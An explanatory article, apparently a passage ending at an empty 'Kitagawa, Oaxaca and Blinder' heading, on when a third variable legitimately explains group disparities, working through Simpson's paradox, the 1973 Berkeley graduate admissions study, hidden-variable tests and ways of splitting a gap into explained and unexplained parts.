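# Legitimate explanations of group disparities: when fairness should be judged within strata and when it should not

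## What does it mean for a third variable to explain a gap between groups?

Universities, employers and lenders often admit, hire or lend to members of one group at a higher rate than members of another. This difference in the rate of favourable decisions is called a gap, or group disparity. Some gaps arise because decision-makers treat the groups differently. Others arise because the groups differ in some other respect, such as where their members applied, and people then say that this third variable "explains" the gap. The word matters in disputes about discrimination because a university that can offer an explanation usually hopes it will settle the matter. The same dispute has arisen again in computer science, where researchers on algorithmic fairness look for mathematical conditions that data-based decisions should satisfy.

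The groups are defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that is unlawful, or at least suspect, as a basis for unequal treatment. Protected attributes vary from place to place. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, US law generally covers race, ethnicity, sex, religion, national origin and age in fields like employment, housing, lending and education, but nothing in US law forbids discrimination by caste.

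The simplest test for a gap is statistical parity: every group receives the favourable decision at the same overall rate. If A stands for the protected attribute and Ŷ for the decision, with Ŷ = 1 the favourable one, the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′)

for any two groups a and a′. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, use the name demographic parity and describe it as perhaps the most common notion of fairness that makes no reference to causes. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a documentation page for a software toolkit, lists further names for it, among them independence, group fairness and disparate impact. To apply the test one needs only two facts about each person, the group and the decision. That is convenient, and it is also the trouble with it. As Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*,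 observe, averaging over a whole group loses information, and some of the lost information may bear on whether anyone did anything wrong.

### Two programmes that treat the sexes alike

Consider a university with two programmes, medicine and computer science, and 2,000 applicants, half of them women. Medicine admits 20% of both its female and male applicants, and computer science admits 40% of both. Each person applies to only one programme, and 800 of the women apply to medicine, compared with 200 of the men.

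| | Female applicants | Female entrants | Male applicants | Male entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Computer science | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Whole university | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 1,000 | 360 (36%) |

Overall, then, the university admits 24% of women and 36% of men. Statistical parity fails by 12 percentage points, although neither programme distinguishes between the sexes. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011), the source of this example, also assumes that all applicants sit a test and that scores don't depend on sex or programme. Medicine's lower admission rate therefore reflects stiffer competition for places, and the women who apply there are no weaker than other applicants.

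Programme is the explanatory variable here. It is associated with both sex and admission, and someone offers it as the reason for the gap. All the people who share one value of it, such as all the applicants to medicine, form a stratum. Both associations have to be present. The university would have admitted 30% of each sex if 500 women and 500 men had applied to each programme, or if both programmes had admitted 30% of their applicants. With two strata and equal treatment inside each, the gap is the product of the two differences. Men are 60 percentage points more likely than women to choose computer science, and its admission rate is 20 points higher than that of medicine, so the gap is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12 points.

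In this arithmetical sense, programme explains the whole gap, because once we know where a person applied, knowing their sex doesn't further help us predict the decision. Such equality within strata is usually called *conditional statistical parity*. But this sense of "explain" also allows some very bad explanations. Žliobaitė and colleagues mention a variable that records whether someone is a wife or a husband, which may well be correlated with both sex and salary. If every wife is a woman and every husband a man, each stratum contains only one sex, so no gap can appear within it, whatever the employer does. Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude that there is no objective truth about which variable is the more reasonable explanation, and that the law or an expert in the field has to nominate it.

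Suppose the university wants statistical parity anyway, with 300 entrants of each sex, and keeps its 200 places in medicine and 400 in computer science. One way is to give women 180 of the places in medicine and 120 of those in computer science. Medicine would then admit 22.5% of its female applicants and 10% of its male applicants, and computer science would admit 60% and 35%, although all the applicants did equally well on the test. Žliobaitė and colleagues call such corrections reverse discrimination, which seems right on these assumptions.

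The university could also reach parity by moving 100 places from computer science to medicine. Each programme would then have 300 places for 1,000 applicants, and 30% of each sex would be admitted without anyone considering an applicant's sex. So the gap results both from which programmes applicants choose and from how many places the university provides in each. Someone who explains the gap by saying that "women applied to the harder programme" mentions the first cause and takes the second for granted.

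### When the gap changes direction

In the example so far, there is a gap overall but none within the strata. In a stronger case, the overall gap runs in the opposite direction to the gap within each stratum. If medicine admits 25% of its female applicants and computer science 45%, while the men's rates stay at 20% and 40%, women do better than men in both programmes by five percentage points. But the university as a whole admits 290 women and 360 men, which puts men ahead by seven percentage points.

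This is Simpson's paradox, named after Edward Simpson, who published a paper on it in 1951. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects half a century earlier. Many writers use the term only for a full reversal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) applies it whenever an association emerges, disappears or reverses as one divides a population. By that definition, the equal-treatment example is also a case of the paradox.

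Mathematically there is nothing paradoxical about it. A group's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in the strata, and the weights are the shares of the group that each stratum contains:

P(admitted | woman) = P(admitted | woman, medicine) × P(medicine | woman) + P(admitted | woman, computer science) × P(computer science | woman).

For the women this gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.29, and for the men 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.36. The women's average is weighted mostly toward medicine and the men's toward computer science. Both the reversal and the milder case before it occur because the groups are distributed differently across strata with different rates.

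A reversal cannot happen if both groups are spread over the strata in the same proportions, because the weights are then equal. Nor can it happen if one group's lowest rate is higher than the other's highest, because an average lies between the lowest and highest rates. Here the women's rates run from 25% to 45% and the men's from 20% to 40%. These ranges overlap, which allows the reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables show a reversal, but it adds that the figure may be of little practical use because researchers can divide their data in a great many ways. People often miss the possibility of a reversal. In a survey of university students described in the same article, only 12% correctly answered that an inequality that holds in both subpopulations may not hold in the whole population.

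*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary university that admits 93% of gender A and 87% of gender B among applicants of one race, and 73% and 69% among applicants of another. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race, but gender B has the higher rate overall, at 83% against 78%. The paper adapted these numbers from a medical study of kidney stones, in which the "genders" were two treatments and the "races" were small and large stones. Doctors had used treatment A mainly on large stones, which are harder to cure. Treatment B's better overall record is therefore no reason to prefer it, and the treatments should clearly be compared on stones of the same size. It is much less clear that a university's admission rates should be compared within strata, in this case within each race. Since the numbers are identical, any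 reason to treat the two cases differently must come from something other than the numbers.

### Confounders and mediators

The difference depends first on the direction of cause and effect. A diagram of the kidney stone example would have points for stone size, treatment and recovery, with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from stone size to treatment, because doctors look at the stone before they choose. Another runs from stone size to recovery. The arrow from treatment to recovery represents the effect the patient wants to know about. Stone size is a confounder in the strict sense, a common cause of both treatment and recovery. The pooled figures mix its influence with that of the treatment, and comparing patients with similar stones separates the two.

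In the diagram for the two programmes, one arrow runs from sex to programme and another from programme to admission. There may also be a direct arrow from sex to admission, which would mean that the university treats women and men differently within a programme. Programme is a mediator, a variable that lies on a causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome. The diagram differs from the kidney stone diagram only in the direction of the arrow between the third variable and the groups. Statistics alone cannot show which way that arrow points because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, any data that could come from one structure could also have come from the other. One therefore has to know something about how the data arose.

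With programme choice, we usually know the direction of any influence, because people have a sex long before they apply and their choice of programme doesn't change it. The claim that sex "causes" the choice still needs care. Ticking a box on a form surely doesn't cause an interest in computers. If sex does influence the choice, it does so through upbringing, schooling, other people's expectations and perhaps the reputation of the programmes themselves, and philosophers still disagree about what it means for sex or race to be a cause at all.

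Many authors nonetheless call such variables confounders. Foulds and colleagues propose a fairness score for cases with "confounder variables", and their example is the department to which people apply. They remark that the department depends on the protected group, which is what makes it a mediator. A University of Toronto teaching handout, *Confounding variables and Simpson's paradox*, likewise treats the best-known real case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, as confounding. Other writers are stricter. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) separates confounders from mediators and puts Berkeley under mediators. The rates within each stratum are the same under either classification, but what they are evidence of depends on which classification is correct.

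A gap that disappears after controlling for a true confounder was never an effect of group membership, but a gap that disappears after controlling for a mediator may have been, because the control blocks the path through which group membership affects the outcome. In medicine, controlling for a mediator would often be a mistake. Suppose a drug prevents heart disease only by raising the level of some chemical in the blood. Among patients with the same level of the chemical, those who took the drug will do no better than those who did not, so a researcher who compared only such patients would wrongly conclude that the drug doesn't work.

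Studies of discrimination control for mediators because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question often concerns one causal path and not the total effect. Its example is a black job candidate who lacks certain qualifications because earlier discrimination kept her from acquiring them. Whether *this employer* discriminated depends on whether she would have had a better chance had she been white with the same qualifications. That seems right as far as the employer's own conduct goes, but the comparison does not address the earlier discrimination. Similarly, comparing applicants within each of the two programmes shows that the university treats like applicants alike, but it does not show that being a woman makes no difference to one's chances of getting in. If nothing else explains the association between sex and programme, being a woman makes a difference of 12 points.

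Comparing groups within levels of a mediator can also mislead when something else influences both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose, in place of the earlier assumption about test scores, that half of the women and half of the men are well prepared, but that women apply to computer science only if they are well prepared. All 200 female applicants there are then well prepared, but only half of the 800 male applicants are. The programme admits 60% of the well-prepared men, 20% of the other men and 40% of the women. It therefore admits 320 men and 80 women, or 40% of each sex, as in the table above. Yet a well-prepared man has a 60% chance of admission and a well-prepared woman has a 40% chance. Preparation influences both the choice of programme and the admission decision, so the men and women within a programme are not comparable, even though preparation is equally common in the two sexes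 overall. Equal rates within strata are therefore good evidence of equal treatment only if there is no such hidden common cause. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, note that most fairness papers which discuss the Berkeley case assume there is none.

A complete and correct causal diagram can show the route by which a disparity arises but not whether that route is fair, a point *Fair Enough?* (2023) makes about department choice. Loftus and colleagues grant that applicants have some say in where they apply, but reply that outside influences shape the choice, since nobody picks the society or the gender norms they grow up with. On that view, the gap between 24% and 36% may be unfair even though no admissions officer acted unfairly. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) allows a variable into the comparison only if it is "legitimate", meaning that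 ethics, the law or both can justify it, but this leaves open which variables qualify. The imaginary university's gap is 12 points overall and zero within programmes. Both figures are correct, so we still need a reason to treat one comparison as the fair one.

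## Did department choice explain the gap in Berkeley's 1973 admissions?

The most famous real case of this kind is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. Berkeley decided on 8,442 applications from men and 4,321 from women, and admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, published in *Science* in 1975 by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, investigated whether applicants' sex had influenced these decisions. Bickel was a professor of statistics at Berkeley, and the other two held posts in its Graduate Division, which received the applications, so the university was to some extent examining itself.

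Bickel and colleagues distinguish bias from discrimination. They define bias as an association between sex and decision that is too strong to attribute to chance. Discrimination occurs when an applicant's sex influences the decision although it has no bearing on their qualifications. A table of admissions can reveal bias, but inferring discrimination from bias requires assumptions. Bickel and colleagues began by assuming that the men and women who apply to any one department are equally qualified, and that the proportion of women among a department's applicants has no important connection with anything else that affects admission, such as how hard the department is to get into.

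On these assumptions, women should have received about 1,771 places, but they received 1,494, which is 277 fewer. A chi-square test measures how far a table of counts differs from what would be expected if two things were unrelated. Under this test, the probability of so large a shortfall arising by chance was practically zero. Bickel and colleagues warn that federal regulators who ended their analysis here would have felt justified in withholding substantial research funds from the university.

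### The search for the responsible departments

The faculty of each department made most of the decisions, so if Berkeley had wrongly rejected 277 women, some departments must have been responsible. Berkeley had 101 departments, counting interdepartmental programmes, but 16 provided no evidence either way because no women applied or nobody was rejected. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, and six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64.

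Even these few results are weaker than they look, since anyone who tests 85 departments will find some extreme figures by luck. In a single fair department, chance would produce a result as extreme as that of the department most biased against women only 69 times in 100,000. But the probability that at least one of 85 fair departments would produce such a result is about 57 in 1,000. For the department most biased against men, the corresponding probability is about 2 in 1,000.

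The shortfall of 277 women came from the mistaken assumption that women applied to departments that were easy or hard to enter in the same proportions as men. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and departments with many female applicants tended to be the harder ones. Across the 85 departments, weighted by size, Bickel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the share of men among the applicants and the admission rate. In the 17 largest departments, which received two-thirds of the applications, the correlation was 0.65.

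*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Female applicants | Women admitted | Male applicants | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 82% | 825 | 62% |
| B | 25 | 68% | 560 | 63% |
| C | 593 | 34% | 325 | 37% |
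| D | 375 | 35% | 417 | 33% |
| E | 393 | 24% | 191 | 28% |
| F | 341 | 7% | 373 | 6% |
| All six | 1,835 | 30% | 2,691 | 45% |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, and men led by only three or four percentage points in the other two. Yet men led by 15 points overall. More than half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to department A or B, which both admitted most of their applicants of either sex.

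Freedman and colleagues recalculate the overall admission rates as if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions. The men's rate becomes 39% and the women's 43%. Nearly all of this four-point lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. The same calculation for the other five departments gives about 33% for each sex. So the table is much better evidence that the men's advantage disappears within departments than that Berkeley preferred women.

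For the whole campus, Bickel and colleagues multiplied each department's admission rate by the number of women who applied to it and added up the results. (They left out five departments that had only one applicant each.) This gave an expected total of 1,433 women admitted. The actual number was 1,493, which is 60 more. Chance would produce a difference of that size, in either direction, about three times in 1,000. Because of where women applied, the expected total was about 337 lower than in the first calculation. The departments admitted 60 more women than this, which leaves the original shortfall of 277.

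The surplus of 60 was unusual. In the four previous years, the number of women admitted differed from the expected number by +24, −4, +25 and +7, and each difference could easily be due to chance. But a small total difference can hide departments biased in opposite directions. Bickel and colleagues give the example of two imaginary departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". One admits 50 women too few and the other 50 too many, so the total difference is zero.

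To look for such cases, they added up five years of data for each of 94 departments. Two had admitted suspiciously few women. One admitted 16 fewer than expected (a 29% shortfall) and the other 40 fewer (7%). Two others had admitted suspiciously few men, with a combined shortfall of 50. Bickel and colleagues suspect that one of the first two departments admitted fewer women because of a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom were men. That may well be a good reason, but it is another explanatory variable, and someone would have to defend it too.

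Department choice explains the gap arithmetically. Bickel and colleagues went further and concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women applicants.

### Were the applicants equally qualified?

That conclusion still depends on the assumption that men and women who apply to the same department are equally qualified. Bickel and colleagues note that one could in theory check this with test scores and undergraduate grades, but they saw enormous practical difficulties and took the assumption for granted. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates would suggest discrimination against women, and if they were less qualified, equal rates would suggest that the department favoured them.

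Judea Pearl, a UCLA computer scientist known for his work on causation, asks on a lecture slide about Berkeley why we should break the data down by department rather than by some other variable. The natural answer is that departments make the decisions. Loftus and colleagues add that conditioning on department makes sense only because we understand that department affects admission and isn't merely correlated with it. These points seem right, but something else could still influence both where people apply and whether they get in.

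The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection in an exchange with Bickel, which Fairley and Mosteller included in their 1977 book *Statistics and Public Policy*. His example of such a hidden variable was the applicant's state of residence. Bhadane and colleagues credit the objection to him and suggest another variable, the technical skills a particular department requires. People with those skills are more likely to apply there and to be admitted.

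A hidden variable can mislead us about every department at once, as it did about one programme in the previous section. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a university with two departments, physics and history, and that half of each sex have a strong academic record. In both sexes, a strong record makes applicants 32 percentage points more likely to choose physics over history. Both departments discriminate against women with strong records but against no one else.

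| | Female applicants | Women admitted | Male applicants | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, strong record | 180 | 108 (60%) | 480 | 384 (80%) |
| Physics, weaker record | 20 | 4 (20%) | 320 | 64 (20%) |
| **Physics, all** | 200 | 112 (56%) | 800 | 448 (56%) |
| History, strong record | 320 | 96 (30%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| History, weaker record | 480 | 96 (20%) | 180 | 36 (20%) |
| **History, all** | 800 | 192 (24%) | 200 | 48 (24%) |

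Physics admits 56% of each sex and history 24%, while the university as a whole admits about 50% of the men and 30% of the women. If the departments had treated women with strong records the same as men with strong records, they would have admitted 436 women instead of 304, ignoring any limit on places. Discrimination therefore accounts for 13 points of the 19-point gap, and department choice for the other six. A statistician who cannot see the applicants' records attributes the whole gap to department choice, because each department admits men and women at the same rate.

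The discrimination stays hidden because the women who apply to each department have stronger academic records than the men. In physics, 90% of the women have strong records, compared with 60% of the men, and in history the figures are 40% and 10%. Yet the sexes are equally strong overall, which is another case of Simpson's paradox, this time in academic records rather than admissions.

Statisticians call the underlying problem collider bias. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) defines it as bias in a measure of association that comes from conditioning on a common outcome of two variables, or of their causes. Here sex and academic record both influence the choice of department, so although they are unrelated among all applicants, they become related within each department. The paper notes that this bias can arise in studies that try to separate direct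 from indirect effects, because they have to condition on the mediator.

The numbers in this example were chosen to balance exactly. It would be a remarkable coincidence if discrimination in each of 85 real departments had exactly offset the strength of its female applicants. But the objection doesn't require an exact balance, because a statistical test misses small differences, particularly in departments to which few women apply. We should also expect some balancing if women who anticipate a hostile reception apply only when their records are very good.

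Equal admission rates sometimes hide unequal standards. Bhattacharya, Kanaya and Stevens (2016), in *Are University Admissions Academically Fair?*, studied a British university that admitted men and women at equal rates and found that it held men to a higher standard. They too couldn't observe every quality that admissions tutors see, so they assumed that applicants who are better on paper also impress tutors more, on average, in other respects. This allowed them to infer which group faced the higher standard. Their finding is about men at a different university, so it isn't direct evidence about how Berkeley treated women.

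### What remains testable

Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the data for Berkeley's six largest departments, allowing for the possibility of Kruskal's hidden variable. They assume that no hidden variable influences both sex and department choice, or both sex and admission. They also assume that no effect runs backwards in time, such as from admission to department choice, and that the way people came to be in the data did not distort it.

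They then state in three ways what it would mean for the departments to be fair:

- **Graphical:** the causal diagram has no direct arrow from sex to admission.
- **Interventional:** if one could set each person's sex and department at will, the admission rate in a given department would not depend on sex.
- **Counterfactual:** no individual's decision would change if their sex were different and their department the same.

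These conditions are not equivalent. A department could toss a coin for each applicant and admit women on heads and men on tails. Every decision would depend on the applicant's sex, which violates the graphical and counterfactual conditions. But the department would admit half of each sex, which satisfies the interventional condition. No one could detect this dependence from admissions figures, even if there were no hidden variables.

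If there are no hidden variables, all three conditions lead to the same test, the comparison Bickel and colleagues made within each department. Clearly unequal rates show that a department is unfair, but equal rates don't prove that it is fair, as the coin-tossing department illustrates. If there may be a hidden variable, even clearly unequal rates don't prove unfairness, because a fair department could admit men at a higher rate if the men who applied were better qualified.

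Something testable remains. Suppose that department *d* is fair, so that whether it would admit a given person doesn't depend on their sex. Let *q* be the proportion of all people whom it would admit if they applied. Since sex is unrelated to the hidden variable, *q* is the same for women and men. The proportion of women who apply to *d* and get in cannot be greater than *q*, and the proportion of men who apply to *d* and are rejected cannot be greater than 1 − *q*. With *A* for sex, *D* for department and Ŷ for the decision, it follows that

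P(D = d, Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) + P(D = d, Ŷ = 0 | A = man) ≤ 1,

and the same holds with the sexes exchanged. These are the instrumental-variable inequalities, which Pearl published in 1995. An instrument is a variable that affects an outcome only by way of some other variable, as sex affects admission only by way of department choice if the departments are fair. Bhadane and colleagues prove that all three conditions again lead to the same test, namely whether the data satisfy these inequalities. If the data violate them, the departments were unfair. If the data satisfy them, some fair process could have produced the figures, but so could an unfair one.

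In their Bayesian test, Bhadane and colleagues started from a prior that favoured no particular set of admission figures, updated it on the Berkeley data, and drew a million samples from the resulting distribution. Every sample satisfied the inequalities. They concluded that the fairness of the departments is "undecidable" from the available data. The result did not change when they varied the prior, and two non-Bayesian tests also found no violation.

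This conclusion is correct on their assumptions, but the test could hardly have come out otherwise. The sum on the left of the inequality can't exceed the share of women who apply to the department plus the share of men who do. Department C has the highest total of the six, at 44% (32% of women plus 12% of men), so it could have admitted every man and rejected every woman without coming near the limit of 100%. The assumptions allow this because every man who applied there might have been someone the department would also have admitted as a woman, and every woman someone it would also have rejected as a man.

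Bhadane and colleagues also give a formula for the possible size of the direct effect. By this formula, if everyone had applied to department C, being a woman could have changed the chance of admission by anywhere from −81 to +74 percentage points. The range is even wider for the other five departments.

Allowing for hidden variables weakens the case for unfairness as well as the case for fairness. Bhadane and colleagues ran the same test on 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, which awarded the distinction *cum laude* to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. In this case the gap remained within academic fields. That would show the awards were unfair if there were no hidden variables, but when the test allows for them, the result is again "undecidable".

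It is unrealistic to assume that no hidden variable exists, but if we allow hidden variables of unlimited strength, we can learn almost nothing from a table like Berkeley's. It is more useful to ask how much better qualified than the men the women in each department would have to have been for equal admission rates to conceal serious discrimination. Answering that would require applicants' grades and test scores, which Bickel and colleagues did not use.

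### What happened before people applied

Bickel and colleagues cleared the admissions committees, but they did not think this settled whether women had been treated fairly. They wrote that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that are more crowded and less well funded, produce fewer completed degrees, and often lead to poorer jobs.

Mathematics is their main example. The Berkeley departments that required the most mathematics tended to be the easiest to enter. Across 83 graduate programmes, the correlation between the admission rate and the amount of mathematics or statistics that the matching undergraduate degree required or recommended was 0.38. Bickel and colleagues suggest that people who lack mathematics crowd into the departments that don't require it. They add that students in the humanities and social sciences take longer to finish, so fewer places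 become free each year. A girl who dropped mathematics at school might therefore have faced stiffer competition for a graduate place years later, even if every admissions committee was fair.

This is plausible, but the admissions data don't establish it. They show where women applied and how hard it was to get in, but not why they chose those departments. Some women may have lacked the mathematics, and others may have preferred English. Some may have avoided engineering because they had heard that Berkeley's engineers treated women badly. If so, part of the "prior screening" that Bickel and colleagues blame on earlier stages of education took place at Berkeley. The data would not reveal this, because women who were discouraged from applying to a department would not appear among its rejections.

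We also can't tell from the data whether Berkeley should have had so few places in the fields that women chose. The calculation that produced the surplus of 60 women takes each department's admission rate as given. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that their verdict on the admissions process does not address standards set on political or moral grounds. They also thought universities had some responsibility for what happens before students apply, and proposed that universities use their influence to get schools to prepare girls and boys equally for every academic field.

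## How is a gap divided into an explained and an unexplained part?

At Berkeley, women's choice of departments accounted for the whole gap. More often, a third variable accounts for only part of a gap, and calculating the size of that part requires an exact definition of equal treatment within strata.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give a definition for algorithms that help judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Let X be everything the algorithm knows about a defendant, g(X) the defendant's racial group, and ℓ(X) a limited set of "legitimate" factors, such as the number of prior convictions. Let d(X) be the probability that the algorithm's rule detains the defendant. The rule satisfies conditional statistical parity if

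E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)].

The letter E means "the average of", and the upright bar means "among people with a given value of". Read aloud, the formula says that among defendants with the same legitimate factors, the average probability of detention is the same in each racial group as in all the groups together. If prior convictions are the only legitimate factor, the rule must detain black and white defendants with two convictions at the same rate, and likewise for every other number of convictions. In the notation for university admissions, with S for the stratum, the condition is

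P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, S = s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s)

for every group a and every stratum s.

The set of legitimate factors needs to be limited, because if it contained everything the rule takes into account, any rule that ignored race would satisfy the condition automatically. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) illustrates this with American car insurers, which for decades charged more in mostly minority neighbourhoods. The insurers cited a higher risk of accidents, while consumer advocates suspected a way around the law. If an insurer sets premiums purely by postcode, black and white drivers within each postcode pay the same, so parity within postcodes holds however segregated the city is. Ritov and colleagues call the condition "vacuous" in such cases.

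They also show that several other fairness criteria have the same form and differ only in what they condition on. Conditioning on nothing gives overall statistical parity. Conditioning on the outcome that a decision is meant to predict, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan, gives equalised odds. Whoever chooses the condition also decides which differences in treatment to accept. When a woman at a consulting firm compares her pay only with that of men in the same position, she implicitly allows the firm to pay other positions differently.

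### Why parity within strata conflicts with overall parity

Suppose a university satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly, and let r(s) be the rate at which stratum s admits applicants of either sex. Each sex's overall rate is again an average of these rates, weighted by where its members apply. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's gives

gap = Σ r(s) × [P(s | man) − P(s | woman)],

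where Σ means that we add up the results for all the strata. In words, we multiply each stratum's admission rate by the difference between the share of men and the share of women who apply there, and then take the total. For the university in the first section that treats the sexes alike, medicine contributes 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.12 and computer science contributes 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24. The total is 0.12, which is the 12-point gap.

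Overall parity requires this total to be zero, which it usually isn't. It is zero if both sexes are spread over the strata in the same proportions, or if every stratum has the same admission rate. These are the only ways with two strata, but with three or more the contributions can also cancel. For example, suppose three programmes admit 20%, 30% and 40% of their applicants. If men apply to them in the proportions 30%, 40% and 30%, and women in the proportions 20%, 60% and 20%, the university admits 30% of each sex. A slight change in where people apply would end this coincidence.

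Overall parity does not guarantee parity within strata, because unequal treatment in one stratum can offset unequal treatment in another. Ritov and colleagues think such offsetting is rare in practice but conclude that the two conditions are "generally incomparable", meaning neither implies the other.

Imposing parity within strata (conditional statistical parity) can even widen a gap. In the first section's example of a reversal, women's admission rate was five points higher than men's in each programme, but men's was seven points higher overall. If each programme admitted women and men at the average of their two rates, medicine would admit 22.5% of each group and computer science 42.5%, and men's overall lead would grow to 12 points. Corbett-Davies and colleagues remark that merely forbidding a rule to use race does not necessarily reduce racial disparities, and they think conditional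 statistical parity mitigates this limitation, but in this example it makes the disparity larger.

### A university that is biased in both programmes

Žliobaitė and colleagues use the same formula to divide a gap when treatment within strata is unequal. In their second example, applicants choose programmes as before, but both programmes now favour men.

| | Female applicants | Women admitted | Male applicants | Men admitted |
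|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| Computer science | 200 | 70 (35%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
| Whole university | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) |

The total gap is 22 percentage points. To find how much of it programme choice explains, we imagine that each programme admits both sexes at a single rate, and calculate the gap that would remain. This requires a reference rate r\*(s) for each programme. Then

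explained gap = Σ r\*(s) × [P(s | man) − P(s | woman)],

and the unexplained gap is whatever is left of the total. Žliobaitė and colleagues call these parts "explainable" and "bad" discrimination.

They use the simple average of the women's and men's rates as the reference rate, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The university that treated the sexes alike had these same rates, so the explained gap is again 12 points. The other ten points are unexplained and match men's ten-point advantage in each programme.

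### The choice of reference rates

The reference could also be how the programmes now treat men, or how they now treat women, instead of the average. If both programmes treated everyone in either of these ways, the gap in this example would still be 12 points, because the two programmes' rates differ by 20 points for men and by 20 points for women.

One could also use the pooled rates, which are each programme's overall admission rates. Medicine admits 170 of its 1,000 applicants and computer science admits 430 of its 1,000, so the pooled rates are 17% and 43%. The difference is 26 points, so the explained gap is 0.6 × 26 = 15.6 points and only 6.4 points are unexplained.

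The pooled rates differ by more because they contain some of the bias. Medicine's pooled rate is close to its low rate for women, who make up 80% of its applicants, and computer science's pooled rate is close to its high rate for men. Medicine therefore looks more selective, compared with computer science, than it is for applicants of either sex. Elder, Goddeeris and Haider (2010), in *Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions*, show that a common method of pooling systematically overstates the explained part of a gap in this way. To get a single figure for the unexplained gap, they favour a regression that includes group membership alongside the explanatory variables. For this university, that regression gives an unexplained gap of ten points.

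Žliobaitė and colleagues justify the average with a model of how discrimination happens. In the model, an assessor scores each candidate fairly, adds a fixed amount for men and subtracts the same amount for women, then admits everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The bias changes the outcome only for candidates near the threshold. If women and men are equally capable, about as many men get in because of the bias as women are kept out, so the unbiased rate lies about halfway between the two observed rates.

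The settings of one of their simulations reproduce the example exactly. Test scores from 1 to 100 are equally common. Computer science adds ten points to every score and medicine subtracts ten. The bias adds five points for men and subtracts five for women. An applicant needs an adjusted score above 70. A woman who applies to medicine therefore needs a test score above 85, which 15% of applicants have, and a man needs one above 75, which 25% have. Without the bias, both would need a test score above 80, and medicine would admit 20% of each sex.

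In another simulation, both programmes had the same standards and the only difference in treatment was the bias against women. Žliobaitė and colleagues trained a decision tree, a program that learns a sequence of simple tests from past decisions, without data on applicants' sex. It still discriminated, because it learned to penalise applicants to the programme that more women had chosen. They call this redlining, which means discrimination through a substitute such as a postcode. They reject the pooled rates as targets for the same reason. A system designed to admit 17% in medicine and 43% in computer science would be harder on applicants to medicine partly because so many of them were women.

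This is a good argument if the model is right, but the model assumes the bias helps men exactly as much as it harms women. An assessor might instead judge men correctly and mark women down, and then the men's rates would be the natural reference. The choice of reference makes no difference to the result here, but it would if the bias varied between programmes. Suppose medicine admits 20% of each sex, while computer science admits 30% of women and 50% of men. The university then admits 22% of women and 44% of men, so the total gap is again 22 points.

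| Reference rates | Equal bias: explained | Equal bias: unexplained | Bias in computer science only: explained | Bias in computer science only: unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 12 | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Women's | 12 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Average | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Pooled | 15.6 | 6.4 | 15.6 | 6.4 |

When only computer science is biased, the unexplained gap can correctly be calculated as low as four points or as high as 16, depending on the remedy considered. If computer science admitted women at the men's rate, it would admit 40 more of its 200 female applicants, and the women's overall rate would rise by four points. If it admitted men at the women's rate, it would admit 160 fewer of its 800 male applicants, and the men's overall rate would fall by 16 points.

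The average also assumes that the number of places can change. In the example with equal bias, it implies 200 places in medicine and 400 in computer science, but the university filled 170 and 430. Žliobaitė and colleagues acknowledge this. They think a fixed threshold makes sense for loans or salaries, where people come one at a time and everyone who qualifies can succeed. They suggest that it may be more reasonable to fix the number of successful applicants for scholarships, jobs and university places.

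That concession counts against using the average in their own example. If medicine kept its 170 places and computer science its 430, and both stopped favouring men, they would admit 17% and 43% of applicants of each sex, leaving an overall gap of 15.6 points. The pooled rates therefore give the right answer when we want to know what gap would remain if a university with fixed places stopped discriminating. The average is better for measuring how the assessors' bias changed people's chances at a given standard, provided that the bias is symmetrical. A report that 12 or 15.6 points are "explained" is incomplete unless it states which reference rates it used.

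### Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder

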